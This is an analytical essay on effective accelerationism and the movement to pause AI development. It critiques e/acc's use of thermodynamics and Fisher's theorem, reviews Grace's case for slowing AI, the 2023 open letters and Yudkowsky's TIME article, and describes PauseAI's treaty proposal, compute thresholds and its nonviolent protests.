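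The founders of e/acc kept Land's account of capitalism and his phrase "technocapital singularity", but made the story hopeful. The New World remarks that Land himself would firmly deny being an optimist. A human reader of Land has no obvious reason to help the process he describes, and the e/acc founders looked for one in physics.

### The argument, step by step

On 10 July 2022 Beff Jezos and bayeslord, another founder, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points that is still the fullest statement of the theory.

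Jezos and bayeslord begin with dissipative adaptation, an idea of the physicist Jeremy England. Free energy is energy that can do work, such as sunlight or the energy in food. Entropy measures, roughly, how far energy has spread out into forms that can't do work. England studied how matter rearranges itself when an outside source keeps supplying free energy. Jezos and bayeslord take his work to mean that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. On their account, life copies itself because more copies use up energy faster, and evolution is a special case of the same principle. They see intelligence as a quicker version of it, since an animal that recognises patterns can find food without waiting for many generations of evolution.

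Next they apply the principle to society. A company or a state is a "meta-organism" made of many people. Companies compete for resources, and under capitalism the resources go to those that are useful to civilisation as a whole. On this view, capitalism is a form of intelligence because it finds energy and uses it to maintain and enlarge civilisation. Mother Jones quotes Jezos's conclusion that giving to charity is a waste, because a charity does not sustain itself and grow as a corporation does.

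Jezos and bayeslord then argue for variety and competition. They cite a theorem by the geneticist R. A. Fisher that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. In their view, central control suppresses differences to make society easier to manage, so in the long run a controlled society falls behind one that adapts freely. They say governments should leave it to the market to determine what a new technology is good for.

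The moral conclusion is that people should follow the "will of the universe" by building larger and smarter civilisations that find more free energy and convert it into utility. This goal is not specific to humans. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* declares no particular allegiance to biological life and says that intelligence will have to move into other materials to reach the stars. Jezos and bayeslord compare attachment to the human form to the belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe. They add that humans would never have existed if every ancestral species had feared its successors.

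They thus treat the direction of history as fixed or nearly fixed, but think people can choose its speed. Yet they also warn that trying to hold civilisation in its present state would be a recipe for catastrophic failure, which implies that the direction is less certain than their argument from physics suggests.

The argument also changes terms halfway through. It starts with the claim that the universe favours turning free energy into *entropy*, but when it introduces the universe's will, it replaces entropy with *utility*. A forest fire turns a great deal of free energy into entropy and very little into anything useful. Even if England's physics established the first claim, it would not be evidence for the second.

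### What Crooks and England proved

Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed, regards the physics as decoration. In *Effective obfuscation*, she says the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", which Jezos and bayeslord cite, seems designed to win over technologists. No standard theorem has that name, which combines three related results. The error matters little, because England did start from one of the three, a relation Gavin Crooks published in 1999.

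A ball rolls across a billiard table and stops because friction turns its motion into heat. The laws of mechanics allow the reverse, in which heat in the cloth gathers itself and sets the ball rolling, but nobody ever sees it. Crooks's relation gives the odds. Suppose a system is in contact with surroundings at a steady temperature T, and gives them an amount of heat Q as it follows a particular path. Then

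P(path) / P(reversed path) = e^(Q / kT)

P(path) is the probability that the system follows the path once it is at the start. P(reversed path) is the probability that it retraces the path from the end, with all velocities reversed and any outside force also running backwards. Boltzmann's constant, k, converts temperature into energy. If Q is three times kT, the path is about 20 times as likely as its reversal. A 170-gram ball rolling at two metres per second gives up 0.34 joules as it stops, which is about 8 × 10^19 times kT at room temperature.

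Nobody can follow every atom in a system, so England extended the relation to states that an observer can recognise, such as "one bacterium" and "two bacteria". Call them I and II, and write π(I→II) for the probability that a system in state I will be in state II after a given time. Averaging Crooks's relation over all the paths between them gives an inequality:

⟨Q⟩ / T + ΔS ≥ k ln[π(I→II) / π(II→I)]

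Here ⟨Q⟩ is the average heat released and ΔS is the change in the system's own entropy, so the left side is the total entropy the process produces on average. The harder a change is to undo, the more entropy it must produce. A change that is a million times as likely as its reversal must produce at least 13.8k of entropy, because the natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8.

This inequality sets a minimum on the entropy that an irreversible change must produce. It doesn't imply that a system which produces more entropy will achieve more, since a stone lying in the sun produces entropy without copying itself. The inequality also compares a process only with its reversal, whereas Jezos and bayeslord need to compare two different futures, one full of life and one barren.

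England has an equation for that too. If a system starts in state A and could end in either B or C, then

ln[π(A→B) / π(A→C)] = ln[π(B→A) / π(C→A)] + ln⟨e^(−S)⟩_C − ln⟨e^(−S)⟩_B

S is the entropy produced along a path, in units of k, and each average covers the paths to the end state shown beside it. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a long post that checks e/acc's use of this work, explains the terms England separated. State B becomes more likely if reaching it dissipates more energy on average, the effect on which e/acc based its theory. But B also becomes more likely if it is closer to thermal equilibrium, if it can more easily turn back into A, or if the amount dissipated varies little from path to path.

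Living things do badly on some of these counts. They are far from equilibrium, which is why a dead body rots. A complicated organism is also very unlikely to turn back into its ingredients by retracing the steps that formed it. So the equation contains opposing tendencies. Nobody can tell which will be stronger without knowing the chemistry in detail, and a biologist who knew that much would have little need for the equation.

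### Trees, planets and black holes

The post tests the idea on real cases. A tree stores some of the energy in sunlight as sugar and later burns the sugar. Without the tree, the same light would warm the soil. The energy becomes heat either way, so the tree produces roughly as much entropy as bare ground would, though plants darker than the ground they cover absorb somewhat more light. Likewise, the Earth as a whole would take in sunlight and give off heat even without life.

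Mercury is another example. Each square metre of it receives between 4.6 and 10.6 times as much sunlight as a square metre of Earth, but Mercury is so much smaller that its total is between two-thirds and one and a half times Earth's. If dissipation mattered most, Mercury would be about as promising a home for life as Earth.

England also assumes that something outside the system keeps supplying it with usable energy. That is true of the Earth, or of a Petri dish that someone keeps shaking, but as far as anyone knows it is not true of the universe as a whole. His results therefore don't show that the universe has a preferred future, let alone a will. Ordinary thermodynamics does apply to the universe, and it predicts that the universe will run down.

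According to the post, anyone who still wanted to maximise entropy should feed black holes, because throwing nutrients into any realistic black hole produces far more entropy than letting bacteria grow on them, however many times the bacteria divide. Nearly all the entropy in the observable universe belongs to its outer horizon, and black holes have the next largest share. The entropy of all the stars together is forty-four orders of magnitude smaller than the horizon's.

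The post objects only to what e/acc concludes from England's derivation, and finds no mistake in the derivation itself. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) is sympathetic to e/acc but also doubts the physics. It mostly agrees that people should align themselves with the will of the universe, but expects that explaining life and consciousness will take new physics, perhaps very different from today's. An e/acc supporter can hold that position, but cannot also claim that present physics has settled the matter.

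### What Fisher's theorem says about progress

Fisher's theorem is true under its assumptions. For example, a population might start with 100 each of two types of organism. One type only replaces itself each generation, a growth factor of 1.0, and the other grows by a factor of 1.2. The mean growth factor is 1.1 and the variance is 0.01. After one generation, there are 100 of the first type and 120 of the second. The faster type is now 54.5% of the population, and the mean growth factor has risen to about 1.109. The increase, about 0.009, equals the variance divided by the original mean, as the theorem requires.

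| Generation | Share of the faster type | Mean growth factor | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.100 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 54.5% | 1.109 | 0.0099 |
| 10 | 86.1% | 1.172 | 0.0048 |
| 20 | 97.5% | 1.195 | 0.0010 |

"Fitness" here means only the rate of growth. Suppose humans are the slower-growing type and the faster-growing type is AI systems that compete with them for land and electricity. If the total population stays constant, humans fall to about a twentieth of their original number within twenty generations, while average fitness rises the whole time. The theorem describes what spreads, and it applies to cancer cells as well as to inventors.

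The last column shows another problem for e/acc. Jezos and bayeslord favor competition because they want to preserve variety, but in the example competition reduces it, and only a tenth of the variance is left by the twentieth generation. A real economy gets new variety from inventors and new firms, but it may also need antitrust laws, a form of central control, to stop the winners from shutting them out.

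The theorem also applies only to differences in growth, and Fisher's own version covers only the part of those differences due to genes. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, however, calls for variance in everything. If variety itself were the aim, it would be better for some countries to halt AI development while others continued than for every country to race.

### From what happens to what people should do

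Even a correct account of where the universe is heading wouldn't show that people ought to help it get there. Philosophers call this the gap between "is" and "ought". A reader who commented on the e/acc text imagined a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines, on the grounds that the universe wills the nutrients in her body to return to the soil.

A defender of e/acc has a good answer that starts from something most people already want, which is for their society to last. If societies that stop growing lose to those that don't, these people have a reason to keep their own growing. This is a version of the race argument, and it doesn't depend on a goal for the universe. But it gives humans a reason to accelerate only if growth keeps them alive, and they lose that reason once the growth may belong to machines that replace them.

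A defender can reply that a future of thinking machines might be good even without people in it. Jezos evidently thinks so, provided the machines are conscious. Yudkowsky said in 2023 that he and Jezos seemed to agree about which actions would lead to which outcomes and to disagree only about whether the outcome was good. But they probably also disagree about what the outcome would be. Yudkowsky expects a misaligned superintelligence to pursue something worthless. Jezos and bayeslord say that nobody need worry about "zombie" intelligence, which lacks consciousness, because it would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage. They offer no calculation or experiment to support this. Like the young Yudkowsky, they trust that whatever becomes most capable will also be good.

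Their practical position was milder than their theory. The New Atlantis reports that Jezos and bayeslord repeatedly said they supported efforts to align AI with human welfare. Bayeslord called this work "reliability engineering," said it was valuable, and complained about tweets that claimed otherwise. They opposed letting fear determine how technology developed.

### Helping the inevitable

E/acc also faces the objection that Drago made to Mechanize, that nobody needs to work for something inevitable. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* makes the point that a person thrown out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey gravity. If people can choose whether to follow the thermodynamic will of the universe, it can't be very strong. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) complains that the movement presents technology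 as an inevitable imperative and subordinates human dignity to it. The same article quotes the slogan "accelerate or die", which implies that there are two possibilities.

Effective accelerationists can also use Chrysippus's reply, since campaigning may be part of how the favoured future comes about. Jezos and bayeslord speak of a bias, which people can work with or against. Land's circle went further, using "hyperstition" to mean a fiction that becomes real because people believe it. For example, if enough investors believe that AI is about to transform everything, they will pay for the chips that let it do so.

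Either reply removes the contradiction but weakens the argument from physics. If campaigning for acceleration can change what happens, so can campaigning against it, and the accelerationist needs a reason to prefer one to the other. A hyperstition is even less like a law of physics, because it stops being true when people stop believing it.

The goal of filling the universe with intelligence is also a poor reason to hurry. If civilisation could use the energy of the stars for a billion years, a ten-year pause would waste one part in a hundred million of that energy. Someone who cared only about the total amount of intelligence should therefore support the pause if it lowered the risk of losing that whole future by more than one in a hundred million. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made much the same argument in 2003.

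The best response is that a pause might never end. Governments could keep extending it until civilisation lost the habit of building anything. E/acc's founders fear this most, and it isn't absurd, given how rarely governments have resumed building nuclear power stations at their former pace. But it is a claim about politics, and thermodynamics doesn't help people weigh it against the danger of going ahead.

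### The case against central control

The most persuasive part of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* does not depend on its physics. Jezos and bayeslord argue that nobody at the top of a society can know enough to steer it. Officials rely on simple models that predict the first effect of a new rule, and perhaps the second, but not the growing number of effects that follow. They also work from incomplete reports, which become less accurate as they move up the hierarchy. If a fact passes through six levels of a bureaucracy and each level has a 90% chance of reporting it correctly, it arrives intact about 53% of the time. Jezos and bayeslord think total surveillance would not solve the problem, because a planner who could see everything would still have to fit it into ideas a human can understand. They also argue that if the people at the top are corrupt, everyone below them suffers.

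The economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known version of this argument in the 1940s. Knowledge of local conditions is scattered among millions of people, and market prices let them act on it without anyone having to collect it. The record of centrally planned economies supports the argument far more than any fluctuation theorem could.

The argument works best against detailed planning. An official who tried to decide which AI products the world needed would probably fail for the reasons Hayek gave. An inspector who enforces a limit on the size of training runs has a much easier job, because he has to count chips rather than predict the economy. The limit itself might still be foolish or set at the wrong level.

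Trial and error also works only if people survive the errors, which is Yudkowsky's point about the lack of second chances, applied to a market. Markets improve because bad restaurants close and other people learn from them. If one failure can kill everyone, trying more approaches adds to the danger. Suppose ten developers each carry an independent 2% risk of causing such a disaster. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. A developer who takes the risk keeps much of the profit if things go well and bears only a tiny share of the loss if they don't, so prices barely reflect the danger.

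Many e/acc supporters think the risk from AI is negligible, and that competing AI systems would restrain each other in any case. They also argue that an authority able to stop AI development everywhere would be a single point of failure, which a tyrant could capture. This is the e/acc argument that most deserves attention from anyone who wants an international halt, and it applies equally to a company that controls the only superintelligence. But it does not show that the danger from AI is small, and someone who thinks the danger is large may reasonably prefer a fallible authority to a race in which any competitor's failure could harm everyone. When Vitalik Buterin proposed d/acc, he shared much of the worry about concentrated power but took the risk from AI much more seriously than these supporters did.

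### Andreessen's manifesto

On 16 October 2023 Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, an essay of about 5,200 words, on the website of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz. He had already added "e/acc" to his Twitter profile. The manifesto brought the movement's ideas to a much larger audience, and its list of "patron saints" included Beff Jezos and Nick Land. Andreessen took the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land and wrote that this machine of markets and innovation "never ends, but instead spirals continuously upward". Fortune (2023) contrasted this claim with hundreds of years of market crashes.

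Andreessen relies on Hayek's argument far more than on thermodynamics. He says that free markets lift people out of poverty, while centralised systems have no need to look after individuals. He also wants growth for the sake of human beings. Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss the essay in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, where their subjects include how technology could improve the quality of life and support marginalised communities. A reader could accept all of this and still find the post-human parts of e/acc repellent.

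In the passage that drew the most anger, Andreessen writes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". A critic in a second article in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and also asked about the lives that AI might end. The question about medicine is not quite fair to Andreessen, because a halt on the most capable systems might delay medical discoveries even if nobody intended it to. The question about deaths is harder for him to answer. If blocking a machine that would have saved lives is murder, then building one that takes lives must be at least as bad, so his accusation can't show that slowing AI is wrong until somebody has estimated how many lives AI would save and how many it would end. Andreessen calls the fear of AI a moral panic, which amounts to assuming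 that AI would end very few lives.

### The man behind "Beff Jezos"

In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. A forensics centre at the University of Colorado Denver had compared recordings of Jezos and Verdon and found that the voices matched. Forbes said publishing his name was in the public interest. Many people, including some who think his ideas could get everyone killed, objected that people should be able to argue under a pseudonym. Verdon accepted the identification, and the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* introduces him as the man behind the Beff Jezos account.

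Once readers knew his name, they could see that he was a trained physicist with a company to promote. Given his training, ignorance can't explain the gap between England's results and the conclusions of 2022. Turing Church reports that Extropic, which Verdon founded to build AI hardware based on thermodynamics, had raised $14.1 million. White observes that Silicon Valley's philosophies all favour whatever makes their followers rich, and this applies at least as well to Andreessen, an investor in dozens of AI companies. These financial interests are a good reason to check both men's arguments carefully, but they don't settle whether the arguments are right.

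### Do e/acc and its opponents share the same roots?

Two weeks after the Forbes article, the philosopher Émile Torres argued in the magazine Truthdig that e/acc and the people it attacks belong to the same family of movements. Torres and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru call this family TESCREAL, after its seven overlapping members: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body. Extropians were an especially optimistic group of transhumanists who argued on an email list in the 1990s. Longtermists give great weight to the interests of people in the distant future. On Torres's account, both sides inherited the dream of a civilisation that spreads through space with the help of superintelligence, and they disagree mainly about how dangerous superintelligence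 is to build.

Turing Church offers first-hand evidence for the connection. Its writer joined the extropians in the 1990s, still calls himself one, and says that e/acc gives him similar feelings. He finds in it the same topics that were discussed on the old email list, from nanotechnology to uploading minds into computers. Verdon named his company Extropic. Yudkowsky also took part in the extropians' discussions, and MIRI began as an attempt to hasten superintelligence. Citation Needed reaches a similar conclusion from what the two sides now believe. White points out that both assume an extremely powerful AI is close, and complains that this draws attention away from the harm AI is doing to workers and artists today.

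Verdon and his co-founder would dispute this account of e/acc's origins. They contrast e/acc with transhumanism, which they find too attached to human beings, and some in the movement call themselves post-humanists. The difference is partly one of vocabulary, since a transhumanist who hoped to live on as a computer program would count as post-human in their terms. But e/acc also draws on Land and French philosophy, which owe little to the extropians.

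The New Atlantis explains the movement's popularity differently. Many of the people who adopted the label did not work on AI. They had watched the public turn against the technology industry after 2016, and e/acc's message was that they could be proud of building things again. In an informal Twitter poll, its followers split about evenly between left and right. Many people who fear AI, meanwhile, have no connection with transhumanism. Yoshua Bengio, for example, spent his career on machine learning before he began to warn about it.

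Torres is therefore right about several founders but much less so about their followers. The shared origins also do not settle the main dispute. Yudkowsky once held something close to Verdon's position and abandoned it while remaining among people who hoped for superintelligence.

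## 2023 to 2024: the first calls for a pause and the founding of PauseAI

In 2022 hardly anyone was trying to slow AI down, even as the founders of effective accelerationism attacked people who wanted to. Most people who feared superintelligence worked on alignment, or at most avoided work that would speed up development. Katja Grace, who worked at AI Impacts, a research group that studies how advanced AI may develop, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that they had dismissed the idea of slowing AI down without examining it.

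Grace retells the history as a conversation. Some people propose to build a godlike, perfectly good machine, because otherwise a worse one might kill everyone. They work on it for fifteen years and give up. Someone asks whether they should try to stop the dangerous machine instead, and they answer that this would mean coordinating a great many people, and they aren't delusional. Grace thinks they judged the two tasks by different standards, because they put huge effort into alignment despite its huge difficulties but took the difficulties of politics as a reason not to start. If Yudkowsky had judged alignment that way in 2005, she says, he would have noticed the obstacles and given up.

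Grace's first guess was that attempts to slow AI would "probably" do good, but she did not claim to know this of any particular attempt, and her main point was that people should think about it. She also had in mind more ordinary measures than a world treaty. Researchers could refuse certain jobs, laboratories could agree in advance on when they would stop, and governments could limit the supply of chips. In the 1940s Leo Szilard and other physicists kept some nuclear research from Germany by submitting papers to journals to establish credit for their discoveries, then asking the editors not to print them.

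### Technologies that people held back

Grace was arguing against technological determinism, and as evidence she listed valuable technologies that people have slowed over concerns about safety or ethics. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Biologists organised a moratorium on early experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then wrote guidelines that prohibited some of them. Hardly any countries pursue human cloning or the genetic modification of people, even though no explicit agreement prevents them and the technology might make them more competitive. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. The list also includes nuclear power, fracking and geoengineering.

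She adds that economic forces are often weak even when nobody opposes a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930.

The list shows that people often slow valuable technologies. It is weaker evidence that they can stop one that promises quick power over their rivals, the case that matters most to Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize. Nuclear weapons are the closest match, and nine countries have built arsenals of them. Some of the restraint was also a mistake. If a strep A vaccine could have worked, the ban may have led to a great many deaths, and accelerationists fear that a pause on AI would do the same.

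Grace's best reply is that superintelligence may not be valuable to whoever builds it. No treaty is needed to stop people from building a machine that spreads caviar on roads, because nobody wants one. If an unaligned superintelligence would kill its makers, people would build one only if they were mistaken about what it would do, and good information might be enough to stop them.

### When it pays to race

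To test the race argument, Grace set out three simple games. In each, two players decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. In what she calls the suicide race, everyone loses 10 units if anyone builds. In the third game, disaster follows with a probability of 50%, and otherwise the arms race applies. These are the average results for one player:

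| Game | You build alone | Both build | Only the other builds | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 9 | −1 | −10 | 0 |
| Suicide race | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |
| 50% chance of disaster | −1 | −6 | −10 | 0 |

In the arms race, a player's best choice is to build no matter what the other player does, while in the suicide race it is never to build. In the third game, the best choice is to do what the other player does, so two players who trust each other can both safely hold back, but two who don't will both build.

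If d is the probability of disaster once anyone builds, building alone yields 9 − 20d on average, which is worse than the 0 for mutual restraint when d is above 45%. If the other player builds anyway, building yields −1 − 10d and holding back yields −10, so building is better when d is below 90%. Between 45% and 90%, the right choice depends on what you expect the other player to do. People whose estimates of d fall in that range have the most to gain from an agreement they can check.

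Lina Khan's 15% is well below the range, so on these numbers someone who shares her estimate should race. But in Grace's game, losing to a rival is as bad as extinction. If losing is only half as bad as extinction, and the gain from winning is also halved, the lower boundary falls from 45% to about 27%. A person's attitude to a pause can therefore depend as much on how bad they think a Chinese victory would be as on their p(doom).

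Grace also built a model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one case, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts everything into speed, and safety work done by one side is half as useful to the other. Even then, you do best in the model by putting everything into safety and giving up any chance of winning, because your research takes the rival halfway to full safety. The result depends on the rival using the research, and Grace says her models are probably not very good. They still show that a less careful rival is not enough by itself to justify a race.

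She also argues that if only fear of China keeps the United States from restricting AI, China could propose that both slow down and expect the Americans to agree. People who treat the rival's conduct as fixed are usually considering the problem from only one country's point of view.

### Three public texts of 2023

Within six months of Grace's essay, three public texts had made the question famous. The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that Tegmark leads. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for a public, verifiable pause that covered every important developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts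 would write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check that developers followed them.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter asked for less than many people thought. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a ban on AI research in general or on products already in use. The letter mentions propaganda and the loss of jobs as well as the loss of control over civilisation, so a person could sign it without believing that AI might kill everyone. The signatories also quoted OpenAI's statement that at some point developers should perhaps get independent review before training new systems and limit how fast they increase computing power, and said that this point had come.

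Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, published by *TIME* on 29 March, Yudkowsky (2023) said that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He argued that researchers had needed more than 60 years to reach the AI abilities of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. That would be about 30 years, or 60 times the pause proposed in the letter.

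He wanted governments to stop all large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, with no exception for militaries, and to shut down the large GPU clusters. Governments would also track every GPU sold and limit the computing power used in training, lowering the limit over the years as better methods let developers do more with the same chips. He thought they should be willing to destroy a cluster built by a country outside the agreement with an airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

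The third text is a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. According to the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (30 May 2023) from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta had signed. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the short preamble, which explains that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the sentence was meant to open up discussion.

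| | Future of Life Institute | Yudkowsky | Center for AI Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it asks for | No training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | No large training runs; large GPU clusters shut down | Priority for reducing the risk of extinction |
| Who should act | AI laboratories, or governments if the laboratories don't | Governments, by international agreement | Nobody in particular |
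| For how long | At least six months | Indefinitely | No period |
| Means of enforcement | Public verification, then a government moratorium | Chip tracking, a falling limit on computing power, airstrikes as a last resort | None |

The heads of the leading companies signed the only text that required nothing of them. Their signatures still mattered, because they made it hard to dismiss the fear of extinction as ignorance of the technology. But while the three executives agreed that the danger deserved priority, they evidently thought the answer was to build the dangerous technology first and more carefully.

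### What followed the letter

The letter has collected 31,810 signatures, including Elon Musk's and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's, but no laboratory paused. MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023) says the pause "didn't happen, obviously". Governments did not impose the moratorium either. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

The letter's design made this likely. A company that paused alone would have fallen behind and made nobody safer. The signatories knew this, so they asked every important developer to stop together, but they had no way to make that happen. They also did not say how anyone could tell, before training, that a system would be more powerful than GPT-4.

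Before 2023, many people in AI safety thought campaigning would do harm. Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, who predicted that a push for regulation would fail and make AI researchers regard safety advocates as enemies, morons and Luddites. She answered that researchers don't want to destroy the world either, and that the median respondent in a survey of AI researchers gave AI a 5 to 10% chance of causing human extinction. Two months after the letter calling for a pause, the heads of three leading laboratories signed the statement on extinction, so the letter had not stopped them from acknowledging the risk publicly. This is only mild evidence for Grace's view, since signing required little of them.

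Yudkowsky's article came up at a White House press briefing within days. One reader who discussed it on the Effective Altruism Forum, under *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, sent it to four friends who had no connection with AI. One friend struggled to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but took the experts' fears seriously and favoured drastically slowing development. Another accepted the need for safeguards but found the article overwrought and its argument incomplete. Other readers feared that it would alienate people who liked AI but might have supported safety work.

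Researchers also began to draft international agreements. In November, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed prohibiting AI development above a certain amount of computing until experts and policymakers were confident that it was safe. MIRI later published a much more detailed draft. By 2025 the Future of Life Institute had moved from calling for a six-month pause to calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and its new statement drew more than four times as many signatures as the pause letter.

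### The founding of PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. He was a database engineer who had co-founded a platform for online democracy and ran a software company. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he had been reading about AI safety for several years. PauseAI writes on its *About Us* page that he put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the danger. The group lists its first public action as a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels on 23 May. By November, members had demonstrated in London, New York, San Francisco and Melbourne, and outside the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In May 2024, they held protests in thirteen countries before the next summit, in Seoul.

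PauseAI is now a network. PauseAI Global, the Dutch organisation, coordinates groups in countries including Britain, Germany, France, Canada, Nigeria and Kenya. Maxime Fournes has taken over as its chief executive, and Meindertsma chairs its board. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own campaigns, and Holly Elmore is its executive director.

PauseAI has never had much money. Its *Legal Information* describes a Dutch charitable foundation, set up in February 2024 and funded by donations, grants and merchandise sales. The foundation can hire staff and give small grants to volunteers, but its board members receive only their expenses. *One year of PauseAI UK* puts the cost of the British branch at about £100,000 a year, which PauseAI Global had promised to cover only until mid-2026. In a 2026 funding appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building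 it*, the global organisation said its own money would run out that October.

Molly White's complaint about philosophies that enrich their followers therefore hardly applies to PauseAI. Its staff, like those of any campaign, have an interest in people continuing to fear what they campaign against, but that interest is small compared with an AI investor's.

### What PauseAI proposes

PauseAI does not expect any company or country to stop alone. Its *Theory of Change* explains that being first can make a company a fortune and give a country a great deal of power. PauseAI treats those incentives as fixed and sees an agreement between governments as the way around them. It points out that treaties have banned blinding laser weapons and CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Neither is a close precedent, because manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals and armies can do without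 blinding lasers, whereas the most capable AI may have no substitute.

PauseAI (2024) set out its plan in a version dated 9 October 2024. Developers would stop training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. A system would count as more powerful if it met any one of three tests:

- it has more than 10^12 parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network;
- developers used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation;
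- they expect it to be more capable than GPT-4.

Work on narrow systems, such as a program that looks for cancer in medical images, could continue. PauseAI's proposal gives regulators something they can measure, which the 2023 letter did not. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. A developer would need roughly 3,200 of them running for three months to reach 10^25 operations, and that many chips are hard to hide from an inspector. The third test is vaguer, because nobody can be sure what a system will be able to do before training it, but it would cover a system that stayed under the numerical limits by using better methods.

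The rules would come from a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would enforce them. Developers would need its approval for new training runs above a certain size. PauseAI suggests a threshold of a billion parameters, which is so low that OpenAI's GPT-2 exceeded it in 2019 and the agency would have to license many harmless projects. Developers would also need approval to release a model, after independent testers had checked it for dangerous abilities. To detect cheating, the agency could inspect data centres and chip factories, monitor energy use, track chips and reward whistleblowers. PauseAI thinks this can work because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

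Under PauseAI's proposal, training could resume once people knew how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. The group asks for both because it believes even a safe superintelligence would be too powerful for one company or country to own. It sets no end date for the pause and accepts that the alignment problem may have no solution, in which case it thinks developers should never train these systems. The proposal is therefore closer to a halt than the group's name suggests. In its 2026 appeal, PauseAI calls the pause "an instrument, not our end goal" and says the goal is to prevent a catastrophe.

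Grace had argued that regulators can slow an industry down even if they don't understand it, since they often do so by accident. This is a good answer for the first half of PauseAI's plan, the pause itself, but not for the second, because an official who has to decide that a superintelligence is safe needs to understand it very well. The proposal contains no safety test that a developer could pass, and in 2024 nobody knew how to write one.

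PauseAI also expects the limits to become harder to enforce. If researchers found a way to train an equally capable system with a tenth of the computing, they would need 320 chips instead of 3,200. PauseAI therefore suggests restricting the publication of more efficient training methods, by the means governments already use against illegal pornography, and perhaps limiting progress in chips. These measures would reach much further into ordinary science and commerce than a cap on a few giant projects. Jezos and bayeslord's warning about central control is a weak objection to counting chips, but a much stronger one to an office deciding which mathematics people may publish.

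PauseAI would also ban training on copyrighted works and make developers liable for crimes committed with their systems. Both measures would slow AI companies, and they might attract artists and other people who don't fear extinction. A reviewer of the Alignment Forum's copy of Grace's essay, *Let's think* (2022), ranked it among the most important posts of that year but worried about this kind of alliance. The reviewer thought it would be easy to win support from people with different concerns but hard to keep their beliefs separate from one's own.

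### Lawful protest, Stop AI and the use of force

PauseAI keeps its protests within the law, and everyone who joins one promises to avoid physical and verbal aggression and to treat police officers and bystanders with respect. The group opposes violence on moral grounds and also calls it "the quickest way to undermine our message". Because people often dismiss their fears as crazy, PauseAI tells members to be extra careful "to not look crazy" and to mention that many of them have technical backgrounds.

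Stop AI, a smaller group based in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence rather than a pause with conditions for resuming. Unlike PauseAI, it practises civil disobedience, openly breaking the law and accepting the penalty. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several of them. Stop AI also requires nonviolence. In November 2025 it said that a member had attacked a colleague and renounced nonviolence, and that it had expelled him and warned the police about him.

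A blockade can attract attention that a legal march does not, and it shows that its participants are sincere. It can also make the cause look extreme to the officials who would have to negotiate a treaty. PauseAI depends on those officials, so it has good reason to stay within the law.

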